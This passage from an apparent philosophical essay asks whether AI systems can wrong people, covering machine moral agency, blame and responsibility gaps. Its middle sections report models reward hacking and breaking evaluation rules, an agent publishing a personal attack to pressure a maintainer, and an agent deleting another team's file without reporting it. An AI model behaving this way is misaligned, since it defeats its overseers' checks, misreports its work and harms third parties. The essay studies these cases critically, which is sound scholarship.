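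The robot would also need moral concepts, which toddlers lack although they can act. Consciousness may seem necessary for having these concepts, because we apparently learn what pain is by feeling it. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno makes a similar claim about wrongness and the moral emotions. He compares someone without these emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies colours by their light frequencies. This person could tell you that a tomato was red but would not grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler thinks the person would still have the concept of red, and could learn that blue makes people feel calm. We already think about other people's pain from the outside. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad, even without knowing what pain feels like.

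Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, counting it as a reason and adjusting one's decision accordingly. Suppose that Aleks will injure a bystander if he takes the quickest way home. He has to notice this, treat it as a reason against going that way and choose the longer route. Véliz would add that he must *feel* the pull of the reason. But Semler doubts that we would call someone unresponsive to moral reasons if we learned that she had made many sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing her. Feelings can also make people's decisions worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

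The most difficult capacity is moral understanding, because someone could follow moral rules perfectly without seeing the point of them. Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. It includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in your own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these seems to require feelings. A natural objection is that nobody could see why torture is wrong without some idea of what it is like to suffer, but Semler points out that we understand much that we haven't experienced. For example, nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, but we can understand why it is wrong to hurt one.

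This doesn't quite answer Véliz, because she requires only some acquaintance with pain, and everyone who worries about octopuses has that. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious and that her claim is somewhat speculative. But she asks why a little experience of pain should be enough to understand morality if knowing everything else about pain is not.

One possible answer is that someone who has felt pain knows *why* people want it to stop, while someone who hasn't knows only that they do. The robot would then lack some understanding, but that may not prevent it from wronging anyone. A man who has never enjoyed music can wrong a violinist by smashing her violin. He doesn't know what playing it is like for her, but he knows she cares about it. Véliz could reply that he must have lost something he cared about himself. The example therefore doesn't refute her, but it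 suggests that he can wrong the violinist without knowing from experience what makes this particular loss bad.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. This distinction may be even more relevant to who can wrong others. Like Kelly, she thinks an agent could act wrongly without being a proper target for blame. She does not think existing AI systems are moral agents of either kind.

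### Contempt, malice and guilt without feelings

Véliz also argues that we can't blame algorithms because they don't feel ill will or contempt. But people can act from contempt without feeling it at the time. A slave trader adding up his accounts might feel only mild boredom. His contempt consists in what he is prepared to do to people and how little he cares about what they want, and it doesn't depend on his mood.

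*Corporate Sincerity* gives a similar account of a company's attitudes. A company is sincere if it intends its words or actions to be taken as expressing its values, and if those values guide it. For example, a shop that puts up a banner supporting its disabled customers is sincere if their needs also affect how it designs its entrances. No one at the shop has to feel anything in particular. By the same reasoning, a company's disregard for people could presumably make it contemptuous even if no one there feels contempt.

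Malice seems to require more, because a malicious person wants someone to suffer. Suppose a zombie learns that you are afraid of being alone. It spends a year driving your friends away, changing its methods whenever you make a new one. It has no further purpose, and it stops only when you are miserable. If Semler is right that a desire needn't involve any feeling, the zombie wants you to suffer and is therefore malicious. Véliz holds that nothing matters to a creature without feelings, which would mean that the zombie wants nothing. Even if she is right, the zombie behaves much more like a spiteful colleague than like a storm.

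Guilt comes after a wrong, if at all, so feeling guilty can't be a condition of having done wrong. But some philosophers think that only an agent *capable* of guilt is a fit target for indignation. Björnsson and Hess try to show that a company could have this capacity, or something equivalent to it. In their example, a rival accuses a company called Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board accepts that the company is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, gives money to environmental causes and begins the long cleanup of the river. It also apologises to the victims and compensates them, because its policy is to do so when it has harmed people. Its employees gradually become more careful. All this could happen even if no employee felt guilty or believed that Acme had done anything wrong.

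Acme seems to have everything except the pain of guilt, and people who are angry with a wrongdoer often want him to feel that pain. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company trying to change its values will come into conflict with its own old habits. Since the company wants to avoid this conflict, they think the disruption can satisfy the retributive side of indignation just as well as pain can. This is hard to believe, because someone whose child fell ill after swimming in the river might want Acme to be sorry as a person would be, and a difficult reorganisation is a poor substitute. But if Acme can't give her what she wants, her complaint can go unanswered and still be a real complaint.

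A moral statement doesn't seem to require a feeling. Kauppinen's friend at the wedding expressed an interest in his admirers that he did not have. But Hieronymi requires a statement's author to evaluate things, so Véliz could object that a creature without feelings evaluates nothing and so has no stance to convey. This objection is better than the claim that contempt must be felt, because it would apply to every act of an unfeeling agent. But it depends on a demanding notion of evaluation. An agent that considers your interests, compares them with its own aims and decides that they don't count has done much of what we mean by evaluating them, even if it feels nothing.

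Suppose a woman's husband hid a second family from her for ten years, and an infallible oracle then told her that he was a zombie. She might understandably feel that nobody had betrayed her, because there had never been anybody there. Or, also understandably, she might think that he had known exactly what she was relying on and had decided that it mattered less than his own convenience. Semler argues in her thesis that an agent without consciousness could not play certain roles in the moral community, and being someone's husband is presumably one of them. But the news would have been just as horrifying if he had always been faithful, so her horror is little evidence of whether his lies wronged her.

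## Whether AI systems can show disregard for people

If Semler is right that an agent can grasp moral reasons without feeling anything, an AI system could in principle wrong someone. That leaves open whether current or near-future systems can take a stance towards the people they affect. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some of them can at least show a lack of good will. Their main example is a self-driving taxi.

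### Two taxi drivers

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that he earns most by driving fast, and that obeying traffic rules usually helps, except when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. It is dark, and his passengers are busy talking. Travis realises that nobody will find out, and he runs the man over.

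Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It has learned the same things about speed and traffic rules, and it monitors its passengers and the road. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit and that nobody will find out, and runs him over.

Travis is ruthless because he doesn't care about anything except money, and the same seems true of Tesber. Altehenger and colleagues try to show that this is literally true of Tesber, against the objection that a machine "doesn't care" only in the sense in which the sea doesn't care about sailors. They rely on *In Praise of Desire* (2014), in which Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, or for its own sake.

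1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if its lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good explains the act.
2. A system like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, which is a desire for something right.
4. Its lack of this desire explains why it ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Altehenger and colleagues defend the second premise using four theories of desire. On the simplest, you want something if you tend to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it believes will bring about profit. A critic might object that Tesber has no beliefs, because beliefs must affect what an agent says, but this requirement would imply that babies, most animals and people who have lost their language through brain damage have no desires either. On another theory, a desire is a state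 whose function is to cause certain behaviour. Evolution and learning gave our desires their functions, and a designer could do the same for Tesber's.

Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory explains wanting in terms of learning from rewards. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Her smile strengthens the connection between what he saw and what he did, so he is more likely to step back next time. On this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his brain treats their smiles as rewards. Many AI systems learn by a similar process, called reinforcement learning. If higher profits strengthen the connections behind whatever Tesber has just done, the theory implies that Tesber wants profit.

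The fourth theory is the least helpful to Altehenger and colleagues, since it identifies a desire with a disposition to have certain feelings, such as pleasure. They reply only that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that Tesber has feelings.

The premise about explanation also needs a defence, because most absences explain nothing. A lack of rain explains why crops failed, but the fact that aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth doesn't, even though their doing so would have saved the crops too. Arpaly and Schroeder propose that an absence explains an event only if the missing thing could easily have been there and would have made a difference. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one in a different environment, and with that desire it would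 have stopped.

An agent can also show ill will, which is worse than lacking good will. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a combat drone whose only desire in battle is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets. They think the drone would show ill will, just as a healthcare robot that wanted to relieve suffering would show good will.

### The objections, and the modest conclusion

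The argument may seem to make toddlers and rattlesnakes blameworthy, since they too have desires but don't want what is right as such. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a toddler or a snake could not easily have had a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people, so the lack of such a desire doesn't explain what they do.

This reply also seems to excuse some people. If Travis had been born unable to care about anyone, he could not easily have had the desire either, so its absence would not explain what he did. Yet Altehenger and colleagues cite Talbert and Watson to support the view that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the relevant sense. The reply also makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend on how easy it was to program differently. If two taxis ran the man over after the same calculation, only the one with the more adaptable software would show a lack of good will.

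The reward theory has an odd consequence of its own. If the engineers switched off Tesber's learning before selling it, Tesber would drive exactly the same way, but on this theory it would apparently no longer want anything. The simpler theory, that a desire is a tendency to act, avoids this problem and is probably better for the argument.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raise another objection. We tend to excuse someone whose values a manipulator has implanted, and they point out that engineers implant all of a robot's values. Altehenger and colleagues answer that how an agent became ruthless doesn't affect whether it is ruthless. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis as he is, it might be unfair to sanction him, but he would still be ruthless. This seems right, and it fits how most people judge JoJo.

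Altehenger and colleagues say their conclusion is weaker than it sounds, in reply to readers who find it too strange to accept. They claim only that Tesber's act is attributable to it, so that we may fittingly call Tesber ruthless and disapprove of what it did. They don't claim that it deserves punishment, that it owes anyone a justification or that we may resent it. They need this restriction because, if toddlers and animals turned out to be blameworthy on their account, that would be tolerable only if the blame involved no harsh treatment. They say their view would have implausible results if combined with Smith and Talbert's view that attributability is all there is to responsibility.

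The restriction also limits what the argument can show about wronging. Altehenger and colleagues avoid claiming that Tesber makes any judgement about reasons. So if its act makes a moral statement, it does so only in the weakest sense, in which people can reasonably take the act to mean that the man didn't matter. Tesber also resembles Watson's Psychlops, which considers nothing except food, because Tesber was never going to give weight to anything except profit. Travis, by contrast, has parents and passengers and knows what it is to be run over, but still gives the man no weight. Nelkin would say that Tesber failed to show respect but did not show disrespect, and the desire account does not refute this.

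### Reasons of its own

Other philosophers think the problem is where an AI system gets its reasons. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, though it needn't be conscious. Gudmunsen thinks artificial agents normally can't do both, because those that respond to moral reasons do so by deferring to people's moral views. Similarly, a man who calls his priest before every decision may behave very well, but the priest is doing the moral thinking. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve, so that nobody designs their values.

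It is a real worry that AI systems that learn morality from what people write may merely defer to it. But children also begin by deferring, and they become autonomous by learning to extend, question and sometimes reject what their parents told them, without having to invent their own morality. If an AI system could do the same, the fact that people designed it wouldn't seem to matter.

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) applies the conditions for responsibility that Christian List and Philip Pettit developed for groups. A language model may face a choice that matters morally and may be able to judge which option is better, but Dai argues that AI systems fail the condition of control, because judging that an action is better differs from being able to take it. This argument was more persuasive when language models mostly wrote text for people to read. Companies now let them run programs, spend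 money and delete files, and an agent that can delete a file can usually also leave it alone.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, deny that AI systems can have moral duties. They think every moral duty depends on being able to exchange roles. For example, if you apply for a loan, you can demand that the bank's employee judge your application on its merits, but you must accept that she could demand the same of you if your roles were reversed. They think a machine can't exchange roles in this way because it doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do and has no fear of death or insecurity to shape its reasoning.

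The first of these reasons may become outdated, and the second would also rule out justified complaints. You would have a complaint against the god who promised to save your child and then lost interest, even though the god could never have been in your position.

A more radical view is that no ability could be enough. According to Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), committing yourself to something means having a position in a practice where other people can challenge you, sanction you and stop relying on your word. People give one another such positions. A language model produces sentences, but people decide whether the sentences are correct and answer for what follows. Fenoglio concludes that no test of a model's behaviour could show that it had made a commitment, however capable it became. Future institutions might give AI systems such a position.

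Fenoglio's view is plausible for commitments that need someone else's acceptance, such as contracts, but less plausible for wronging in general. The alien visitors who have a morality but deny that it covers human beings hold no position in any human practice, because we have not yet admitted them to one. It would be strange to conclude from this that they wrong nobody when they land on a street full of people.

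### Asking a machine why

When someone treats you badly, you may want an explanation before you decide what to think of them. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, proposes that engineers design some machines to give such explanations. A machine is technologically answerable if it can recognise when a person is demanding an answer and respond accordingly. Tigard bases this on McKenna's model of responsibility as a conversation.

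In one of Tigard's examples, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights have gone down, and it tells her that she sleeps better if the evening starts at seven. In another, a music app explains that it recommended a song because the record label had paid to reach listeners like the user. Tigard doesn't think an answer has to be a full technical explanation, or even a reason. If you ask a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, you want him to apologise or close his mouth, not tell you that he needs to breathe.

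Altehenger and colleagues credit Tigard with arguing that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense, but his article claims less. He thinks true answerability depends on distinctively human capacities, and he offers only an analogue of it for machines. He mainly worries that people will lose touch with a world full of devices they can't understand. To address that worry, an answer that satisfies the user may be enough.

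A machine's explanation of its action can settle whether it showed disregard for someone only if the explanation is true, because on Scanlon's account an act's meaning depends on the agent's actual reasons. An app could tell every listener that it chose a song with their happiness in mind, whether or not this was true. *Should Care Robots Answer?*, which discusses robots in nursing and care, accordingly includes sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards among the components of answerability. Language models now routinely answer questions about their reasons, usually sensibly, but it is difficult to find out whether their answers are sincere.

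### What a language model accepts

If you ask a language model whether a lodger may read his landlady's diary, it will answer no. It can also explain why privacy matters, apply the rule to her phone and state agreement with it. A person who gave these answers would seem to know, understand and endorse the rule. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many explanations of why people shouldn't read each other's diaries.

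Early tests mostly examined what models said. Dai describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 took a version of the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to measure moral development, and scored in the range of a graduate student. Cleckley's patient Frank might have done well on the test too. Finlay doubted psychopaths' moral answers because their conduct didn't match, and we can also compare language models' answers with their conduct.

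Good answers are still some evidence of moral understanding. If a model can apply a rule to a case unlike any that people have written about, and notice when the reason for the rule no longer holds, it has more than a memorised formula. These abilities make up much of moral understanding as Hills describes it. But such answers can't show whether the model treats the rule as binding on itself.

Some AI companies want their models to understand the reasons for the values or principles they are taught. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company hopes the model will have, explains the reasons for what it asks so that Claude might come to hold these values as its own. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI said in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial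 AI*, that it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that training influences whether Claude endorses the document, so it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The endorsement could still be real, just as people can really value honesty because their parents brought them up to. But training can also reward a model directly for saying that it endorses a norm, and the model would then say so whether or not the norm influenced the rest of its behaviour.

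Some research suggests that models have a little self-knowledge. Fenoglio describes studies in which models trained to behave in a particular way could report that tendency when asked. Other experiments found a limited and highly unreliable kind of introspection. So a model's report that it accepts a rule is only weak evidence that it does.

Conduct would be better evidence. Someone who endorses a rule usually keeps it when breaking it would be useful and nobody is watching, objects when others break it, and tries to make amends after breaking it himself. None of this requires feelings, and Björnsson and Hess's imaginary company could do all of it. But no single one of these behaviors would be proof. The photographer who leaves his camera in his bag because the villagers smash cameras behaves just like one who respects their grief, until he visits a village where nobody minds a camera being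 out. We have to vary the incentives to tell the two apart.

### Rules that systems can state and still break

Reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, describes systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring program or interfering with the set-up. METR found that the models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

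One of the tasks was to make a training program run faster without changing its result, a large set of numbers called weights. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* explains that the scoring program timed the run and compared the new weights with a reference copy. A model could therefore skip the training and hand in the copy. METR found that models cheated in almost every attempt. A smaller comparison, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, tested five models in four scenarios. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

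The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. Models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules specified which systems they could attack. AISI used another language model to search the records for rule-breaking. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate of rule-breaking across the five models ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

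In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI also asked the models about what they had done. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. In some cases, though, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took the action.

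The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test shows how much models differ in how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The table combines figures from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

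| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats much more often than Gemini 4 Neon, and ignorance that cheating is wrong is unlikely to be the reason. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that much of the difference comes from the details of training. An agent that cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred may have adopted the rule against cheating in some sense, or it may have learned that cheating in tests like these brings no benefit.

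### Knowing violation or failure of training

Some models considered whether an action was cheating and then took it, and others disavowed the strategies they used. This is evidence that some violations are knowing. We would say that a person who did this knew the rule and flouted it.

A simpler possible explanation is that the disavowal and the cheating are two separate habits. If engineers reward a model whenever its work passes a test, it learns to pass tests, and it may learn from other parts of its training to say that cheating is wrong. The man who stole from his sister knew it was wrong as he did it, but a model that condemns cheating in one conversation and cheats in another may never have applied what it said to what it was doing.

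Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments that help to separate these explanations. The 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. When the record marked the teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when Vaid changed only its label from accepted to rejected.

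This makes plain ignorance a poor explanation, since the agents were shown a label marking the work as unacceptable. But they may just have been continuing a pattern without considering the label, as someone might follow a crowd across the road without noticing the red light. In a further experiment, Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had earlier seen an empty record. If the agents had accepted a norm against cheating, one bad example would hardly have weakened it so much.

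A violation can be both knowing and a failure of training. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. That seems more like a change in how the models were generally disposed to act than an isolated bad habit. If any evidence could support attributing character to a machine, this kind would.

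Still, most reward hacking isn't aimed at anyone. A scoring program has no moral claims, and although a user who receives faulty work may have a complaint, the model may not have considered her at all. But Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which an autonomous AI agent did target someone. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected the agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into changing his mind.

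Psychlops could never have done this. The article could put pressure on the maintainer only if he cared what people thought of him, and the agent's plan apparently relied on that. Talbert could reasonably say that the agent treated the harm to the maintainer as no reason to refrain. A sceptic could say that the agent had reproduced a familiar online pattern, in which rejected contributors write angry posts, without having any view of the man it was writing about. To choose between these descriptions, we would want to know whether the agent would have dropped the plan if it had learned, for example, that the maintainer was seriously ill, and we can't determine that from a single incident.

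### One deleted file

One of Faisal's examples, from Gray Swan's tests, is a useful test case because it affects other people. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that saves programmers from repeating slow work. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Suppose this happened in a real company and the team lost a day's work as a result. The agent had registered that the file was in use, and when asked, it says that nobody should delete a colleague's files without permission. The table applies the main criteria for wronging or showing disregard to this case. Some verdicts are undecided because nobody has run the right experiment, and others because philosophers disagree about what would count.

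| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The victims have a claim | Met | The team was entitled to have others leave its file alone. |
| The agent controls what it does | Met | It could have deleted something else or asked first. |
| It knows the rule | Met | It can state the rule and had registered that the file was in use. |
| It understands the reason for the rule | Undecided | It can explain the reason, but we don't know whether the explanation ever guides what it does. |
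| It is able to follow the rule | Met in part | It can leave files alone. Whether it can do so for the team's sake is unclear. |
| It endorses the rule | Undecided | It says so, but training could produce the words without the commitment. |
| Its lack of a good desire explains the act (Altehenger and colleagues) | Met, on their account | Its designers could have given it a desire to protect other people's work, and it would then have left the file alone. |
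| People could reasonably see the act as disregard (Kauppinen) | Met | It deleted a file that it had registered as in use, and told nobody. |
| It judged that the team's interests were no reason to stop (Talbert) | Undecided | It may have given them no weight, or never considered them. |
| It took such treatment to be acceptable (Hieronymi) | Undecided | What it says suggests that it did not, but models' reports about themselves are unreliable. |
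| It can think of itself as able to wrong others and be wronged (Wallace) | Undecided | It can produce the sentence, which proves little. |
| It can feel guilt (Macnamara) | Undecided | It can apologise and restore the file. Björnsson and Hess might accept an equivalent of guilt. |
| It has felt pleasure or pain (Véliz) | Unmet, on her view | She thinks we have no more reason to attribute feelings to algorithms than to rocks. |
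| It could exchange roles with the team (Brand and Nannini) | Unmet, on their view | They think a machine lacks the human vulnerability that this requires. |
| People have given it a position in their moral practices (Fenoglio) | Unmet | The company would hold an employee or a supplier to account, not the agent. |

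## Who has wronged a person harmed by a machine

Ruth is well qualified and applies for a job she badly wants as a software engineer. A program scans her CV and gives it two stars out of five, and because the company only looks at applicants with four or more, nobody there reads it. The program learned what a good applicant looks like from the company's past hiring, and it marks down any CV containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon developed a program with this fault but scrapped it, and says it never used it.

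Most people would say that somebody wronged Ruth. But if the program can't have done so, because it can't take a stance towards her and owes her nothing, then perhaps nobody wronged her and she was just unlucky. Perhaps the people who made or used the program wronged her. Or perhaps the company wronged her simply by letting a program decide, and would have wronged her even if the program had rated her fairly. The answer affects what she can ask for. As Diberardino and colleagues point out, saying that someone wronged you usually implies that they owe you more than if you had merely been harmed.

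### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible. We normally hold people responsible for what their machines do because they could have known what would happen and prevented it. Matthias thought this might not be true of machines that learn, since even their makers may be unable to predict or control them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He thought it could be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for what such a weapon did on its own, and that there would be no point in punishing the weapon because it can't suffer.

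Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes the two conditions that the argument relies on, control and knowledge. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system causes harm, sometimes no human being had that control or foresight.
3. The system isn't morally responsible either.
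4. So sometimes nobody is.

The second premise doesn't fit Ruth's case very well, because the company could have compared the program's ratings of men and women before relying on them. It is more plausible when no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. But even then, the argument shows only that nobody is responsible, not that nobody wronged her. The traveller who took the wrong suitcase wasn't to blame either, but still seems to have wronged its owner. A company that turned Ruth down because of an undetectable fault might likewise have wronged her without being to blame.

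The philosopher Linda Eggert raises a problem that bears more directly on wronging. She focuses mainly on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which she thinks may have agency without duties. They act with a good deal of independence from their builders, but they aren't bound by moral duties as we are. Suppose that violating a right means breaching a duty, and that a self-driving car kills a pedestrian without any human error. The pedestrian had a right not to be killed, but it is hard to find anyone who breached a duty to him.

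Eggert considers several solutions and finds none satisfactory. We could call the death bad luck, like a lightning strike, but that seems to take the pedestrian's right too lightly. We could follow Thomson and hold that something can violate a right without being a responsible agent, but then a falling boulder could violate one too. Engineers could give the car a set of moral rules so that it acted as though it had duties, but Eggert objects that keeping a duty involves knowing you have one. The rules might well save lives, but if the car killed the pedestrian anyway, we still wouldn't know who had wronged him.

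Kiener thinks that in such cases there are too many responsible people, not too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which is having to explain and justify what you did. He proposes that you are answerable for a harm if you caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if you fully met that obligation. Williams's blameless lorry driver, who ran over a child, is answerable on this view because all drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents.

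Kiener supports this with a point from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach and don't, that reason still counts in favour of doing the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver can't undo the accident, but he can face the child's parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he was being careful. If he told them it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would be disrespecting them.

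In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road is clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which wouldn't have happened with different software or different tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the crash. They would still be answerable if testers, regulators and safety consultants were also involved, though some people might have a stronger obligation to answer than others.

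Shoemaker disagrees about the lorry driver, because the accident didn't reflect any judgement of the driver's. But even if Kiener is right, someone can be answerable for a harm without having wronged the person who suffered it. The driver owes the parents an explanation because of the accident, and he may wrong them only if he refuses to give one. Similarly, a dozen people might owe Ruth an explanation without having wronged her. Being owed an explanation would still be useful to her. If the company told her that the computer had decided and then stopped answering her emails, she would have a complaint about that, whatever the truth about her rating.

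### The makers and the users

The obvious answer in Ruth's case is that the company wronged her, because it owed every applicant fair consideration and didn't give it to her. The company can have wronged her even if the program isn't an agent, just as a quarry company can be to blame for a loose rock. The program's makers may also have wronged her if they knew about the fault or should have found it.

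People usually make many of the decisions that shape what a program decides. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a program to judge who is creditworthy. The bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about getting each case right, and so accept a program that turns away many people who would have repaid. The bank has then chosen which mistakes it is willing to make, even though the program performs the calculation.

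*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a real example, a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had systematically denied care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that UnitedHealth knew the tool had an error rate of 90 per cent and kept using it because fewer than 1 per cent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the tool only as a guide. If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth wronged the patients, and we can see this without a theory of machine agency.

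Killoran and Park add that we can rarely trace every cause of a plane crash or a drug's side effects either, but we still hold people responsible for how they designed, approved and used the product.

A critic may object that this treats the program as a mere tool. The more independently a system acts, the less its acts seem to belong to the company that runs it. Suppose you send a robot porter to collect your suitcase, and it brings back someone else's because of a fault nobody could have discovered. You would probably feel you should apologise to the owner, since you chose to send a machine into a hall full of other people's luggage. Suppose instead that it wandered off, broke into a house and stole a necklace, and you had no reason to expect anything of the kind. You would return the necklace, but your apology would be closer to an expression of sympathy.

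The difference seems to be whether the machine was doing the job it was given. Ruth's program was rating applicants on the company's behalf, as it was meant to, so the objection doesn't help the company. The objection is stronger when a system departs from its task. The agent that published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer is closer to the robot with the necklace, assuming nobody had asked it to write about him. Whoever set it running may have been careless, but if they took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to say they wronged him by publishing the article.

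### Handing over the decision

Suppose Tom, a prisoner, applies for parole. The parole board has handed its decisions to a program that is unbiased and as accurate as the best experts. The program denies him parole, as the experts would have. Susienka thinks the board may still have failed him. Her examples are mostly judges and doctors, who already have duties to the particular people they decide about, but her argument seems to apply to a parole board too.

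1. When a decision could change someone's life, respect for him requires someone to make it who recognises him as a moral equal and appreciates what is at stake for him.
2. Only a moral agent can do this.
3. A program is not a moral agent.
4. So leaving the decision to a program fails to respect him, even if the program decides correctly.

The respect in the first premise is what Darwall called recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. Susienka describes giving it as "bearing the moral weight" of a decision, which means that someone has to take the decision as their own, knowing what it will mean for this particular person. She adds that a program would judge Tom by things like his postcode, and so give him "a report about people like me in certain limited respects" when he deserves a judgement about his own case.

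Susienka also thinks that people lose something when they hand over such decisions. Having to sentence particular people keeps a judge asking whether the law is a good one, and it is easier to stop asking when passing on a program's sentences.

The board could have a person approve each of the program's decisions. Susienka doubts this would be enough, because people under pressure to be efficient would rarely overrule the program. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

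Eggert thinks that some decisions should be difficult, and that a moral agent finds them difficult because it sees what they involve and cares about getting them right. The difficulty may matter a great deal when someone decides on a prison sentence, though it doesn't when a machine sorts recycling.

Part of Susienka's argument is weak, because people also predict what a prisoner will do from what similar prisoners have done. A board member who has never met Tom has little else to go on. If a board member decided carelessly, after two minutes with Tom's file, Tom would have much the same complaint as if a program had decided. This suggests that the wrong lies in nobody taking his case seriously, which can happen with or without a machine.

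The problem is more serious when the program decides better than the board. Suppose the board would have wrongly kept Tom in prison for another two years, and the program would have released him. Tom might reasonably prefer the program's correct decision to a wrong one made by people who feel how serious it is. Susienka concludes that people sometimes have a right to a human decision, but people can usually waive their rights. If Tom asked for the program, it would be odd to say that the board wronged him by using it. The board members might still lose something as moral agents, but that loss wouldn't wrong Tom.

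Delegating a decision to a machine can plausibly wrong someone who wanted a person to make it, when a great deal is at stake and whoever delegates it already has duties to him. This does not help Ruth much, because she had no relationship with the company and few applicants expect anyone to agonise over their CV. Her complaint is that the program marked her down for belonging to a women's chess club, not that a program assessed her.

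Susienka's argument is still relevant to the expression requirement because it depends on the idea that an agent incapable of recognising you as a moral equal can't respect you. This incapacity might prevent a program from wronging Tom, but it is also why it may be wrong to let the program decide about him.

### Discrimination that demeans

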